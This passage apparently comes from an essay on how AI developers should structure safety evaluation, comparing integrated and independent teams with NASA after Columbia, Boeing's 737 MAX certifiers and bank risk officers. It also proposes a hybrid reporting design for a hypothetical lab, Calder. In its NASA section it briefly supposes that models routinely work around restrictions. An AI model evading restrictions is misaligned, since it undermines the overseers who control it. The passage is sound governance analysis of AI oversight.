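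Schuett concedes that audits have several weaknesses. They can slow down releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably still have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Senior managers can also gain informal control of an audit team, even if it is formally independent. And few people know both auditing and AI, so an independent auditor could know too little to object to anything important. This last weakness also supports the argument for integration, since the people best able to spot a bad test are usually those who build such tests.

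The pace of releases also makes auditing difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would come after about three releases. They expect findings about who may make which decisions to last longest, and findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest because attackers keep inventing new tricks. An annual audit at Calder would therefore do better to check whether the risk officer's objections reach the board than to repeat the virology test.

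### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson's October 2026 essay about leaving OpenAI focused more on who works at the company and how fast they work than on reporting lines. According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson wrote of having "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", or running nuclear reactors or protecting the financial system. Robinson argued that frontier developers should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," Robinson wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

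An independent safety department would not by itself provide that experience or more time for each model. Robinson said staff were too rushed to consider big changes, let alone make them, and concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come partly from outside the company.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) carried the same reply. Pusateri also listed improvements to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring, but his statement, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, did not address the complaint about experience.

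Some evidence supported OpenAI's position. Constantin reported that in the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Safety staff had been reporting to a research executive for nearly three months by then, so the merger had not made it impossible to stop a launch. But a failed test is the easy case, and the dispute over independence is mostly about results like Calder's 48%, which outsiders rarely hear about.

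Robinson's comparison with nuclear power also has a weak point. A nuclear operator runs much the same reactor for decades and can learn its faults, whereas an AI developer replaces its model several times a year. Slow planning would probably require slower releases, which both Robinson and OpenAI's competitors would presumably welcome.

### Columbia and NASA's safety organisation

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board spent nearly seven months on the case, examining over 30,000 documents and holding more than 200 formal interviews. Its August 2003 report gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

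The board found that the shuttle's safety offices depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which made it hard for them to give independent advice. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA created the post of safety chief at headquarters. The Challenger commission had intended the chief to direct the programme's safety staff, but the chief only set policy and gave advice. NASA therefore had a separate safety office for most of the next 17 years without getting much independence from it.

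During Columbia's last flight, safety representatives attended the important meetings but did not challenge the conclusion that the foam was harmless. Engineers did challenge it and tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers never obtained any. Foam had come off on 65 of the 79 shuttle flights with usable images, and managers had grown used to it.

The investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. They also wanted the safety chief at headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. One of their models was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, which separates the people who build a submarine from those who certify it. By the Navy's count, it lost a submarine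 outside combat about every three years between 1915 and 1963, but it has lost none certified under SUBSAFE since.

Supporters of integration and supporters of independence can both cite this case. The people who saw the danger were engineers close to the work, as supporters of integration would expect. They failed because the managers they had to persuade were also responsible for the schedule, and because the safety staff, who might have taken the warning further, depended on the same programme.

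NASA is a good comparison for AI companies on funding and on how organisations get used to problems. A safety team that must ask research executives for computing power is in much the same position as NASA's safety offices. A developer that sees its models work around restrictions every month could also get used to it, as NASA did with foam strikes. The comparison is weaker on technology, because NASA's engineers had one vehicle and a physical cause they could test, while AI evaluators often can't say why a model did something. The evidence also comes from a single accident, which the investigators studied knowing how it had ended, and they could not count how often similar organisations had caught similar faults.

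### Boeing's employees as certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some employees whom Boeing pays to check on the agency's behalf that an aircraft meets safety rules. It does this because, as in AI, the company employs most of the people who understand the design, and the regulator would struggle to hire enough of them.

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to such a failure in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf knew this but did not tell the agency.

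The investigators also obtained a November 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. In it, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, and employees under pressure may have been more willing than others to respond, or more afraid to. Still, a large minority of the people certifying an aircraft evidently did not feel free to object.

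Other investigators blamed delegation less. An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an effective part of certification, and recommended improving it rather than ending it. The crashes also had other causes, including assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, which an independent engineer might have shared.

Like AI evaluators, Boeing's certifiers work among the developers, depend on their employer for their careers and have to judge a product that it badly wants to sell. The AI case is more worrying because an evaluator at OpenAI or Google applies thresholds that the company wrote, and no American regulator has to certify the model before people use it. Boeing's employees applied detailed public rules, and a regulator could take the decision back.

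### Banks in the crisis of 2008

Banks provide the only evidence here that compares many organisations. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid studied 372 US banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive had significantly better share returns and returns on equity in 2007 and 2008, which mostly meant smaller losses. More general signs of good governance, such as board independence, mostly did not predict better results.

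Ellul and Yerramilli reached a similar result in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, based on factors such as whether the risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that had scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

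Neither study can show that the reporting line caused the difference. A cautious board may both want to hear from its risk officer and refuse to buy dubious mortgages. If so, changing whom the risk officer reports to at a reckless bank would make little difference. This explanation is hard to rule out because researchers can't assign reporting lines to banks at random.

A third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), followed 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complicated derivatives that later caused trouble. The researchers suggest that risk officers favoured these products because they wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for managing risk.

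The second cause is close to Elon Musk's objection to separate safety departments. A researcher at Calder who knows that a risk officer will look at the model in three weeks may worry less about it today. However, this study is about whether a bank had a risk officer, while the first two are about how much standing the officer had. All three results are consistent if a weak risk officer does harm and a strong one helps.

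The comparison with AI companies is weakest here. Banks could estimate risk from decades of data on bad loans, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. More importantly, these studies mostly measured harm to the banks and their shareholders. A board that hears about a bad loan has a financial reason to act. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares, so directors who get an honest report might still approve the release. How well a reporting line to the board works therefore depends on how much reason directors have to act on what they hear, which is the main argument for letting a body like Anthropic's trust choose some of them.

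### Embedded staff with a second line to the board

Companies can combine the two positions, because a reporting line includes several powers that can be split between managers. Calder could leave its eight evaluators at their desks in the research department, with access to every training run. The head of research would still plan their daily work, but the risk officer would set their pay, decide on their promotion and dismissal, and control their computing budget. The risk officer would also meet the board's risk committee four times a year without the chief executive present.

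The evaluators would tell the head of research about the 48% result the same day, so the researchers could start changing the training. They would also send it to the risk officer, who could pay for another 400 problems without asking anyone in research. If the head of research still wanted to release on time and the risk officer disagreed, they would take the dispute to the chief executive, and the board would hear about it by its next meeting.

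NASA adopted something like this after the Columbia shuttle disaster. Its technical authorities, who include engineers and safety specialists, work with the programmes but have separate funding and their own reporting line to headquarters. A disagreement can go up both reporting lines as far as the head of the agency.

Boeing's experience shows that a second reporting line gives staff little protection if the first one still decides their pay rises. After the crashes, Boeing changed the management of the employees who act for the FAA, to protect them from interference. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress, drawing on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of documents, found the new structure better but thought that it still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking of staff for layoffs.

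Reporting to two bosses also has drawbacks. An evaluator can get contradictory instructions, and researchers may stop speaking freely to a colleague who also reports elsewhere. The company also has to decide whether a release goes ahead while the bosses disagree. If it does, the head of research can get their way by waiting, and if it doesn't, the risk officer has a temporary veto. OpenAI chose to stop by default when alarms are raised during training, but it has not announced a default for launches.

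Developers already have parts of a mixed design. Nvidia's chief security officer works for the head of software engineering and also briefs the board's audit committee. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits on the non-profit's board and can observe all of the for-profit company's board meetings. Sam Altman left the committee in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter said the committee can ask OpenAI to delay a release until it adds protections, but he declined to say whether the committee had ever had to.

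A committee like that depends on the information it receives. Not For Private Gain (2026), which follows OpenAI's restructuring critically, sees early signs that the non-profit is not overseeing the company as closely as the agreements intended, and thinks it may lack the staff and access to do so. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public. Giving evaluators a protected line to Kolter's committee would provide the committee with its own source of information at little expense, since the evaluators already do the tests.

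Gomez and colleagues describe a similar mix for audit. A company employs its own head of audit, who knows where to look and is allowed to see secret material, and hires outside specialists for particular questions. This addresses two of Schuett's worries, because the specialists have skills that auditors lack and are harder for managers to influence, although the company still pays them.

Some politicians want to take that choice away from the companies. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) called for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", which the senator's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. An outside auditor would not replace staff who can change a model during training. But evaluators who know that an outsider will read their notes have stronger grounds to refuse if the head of research asks them to record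 a failing result as a pass.
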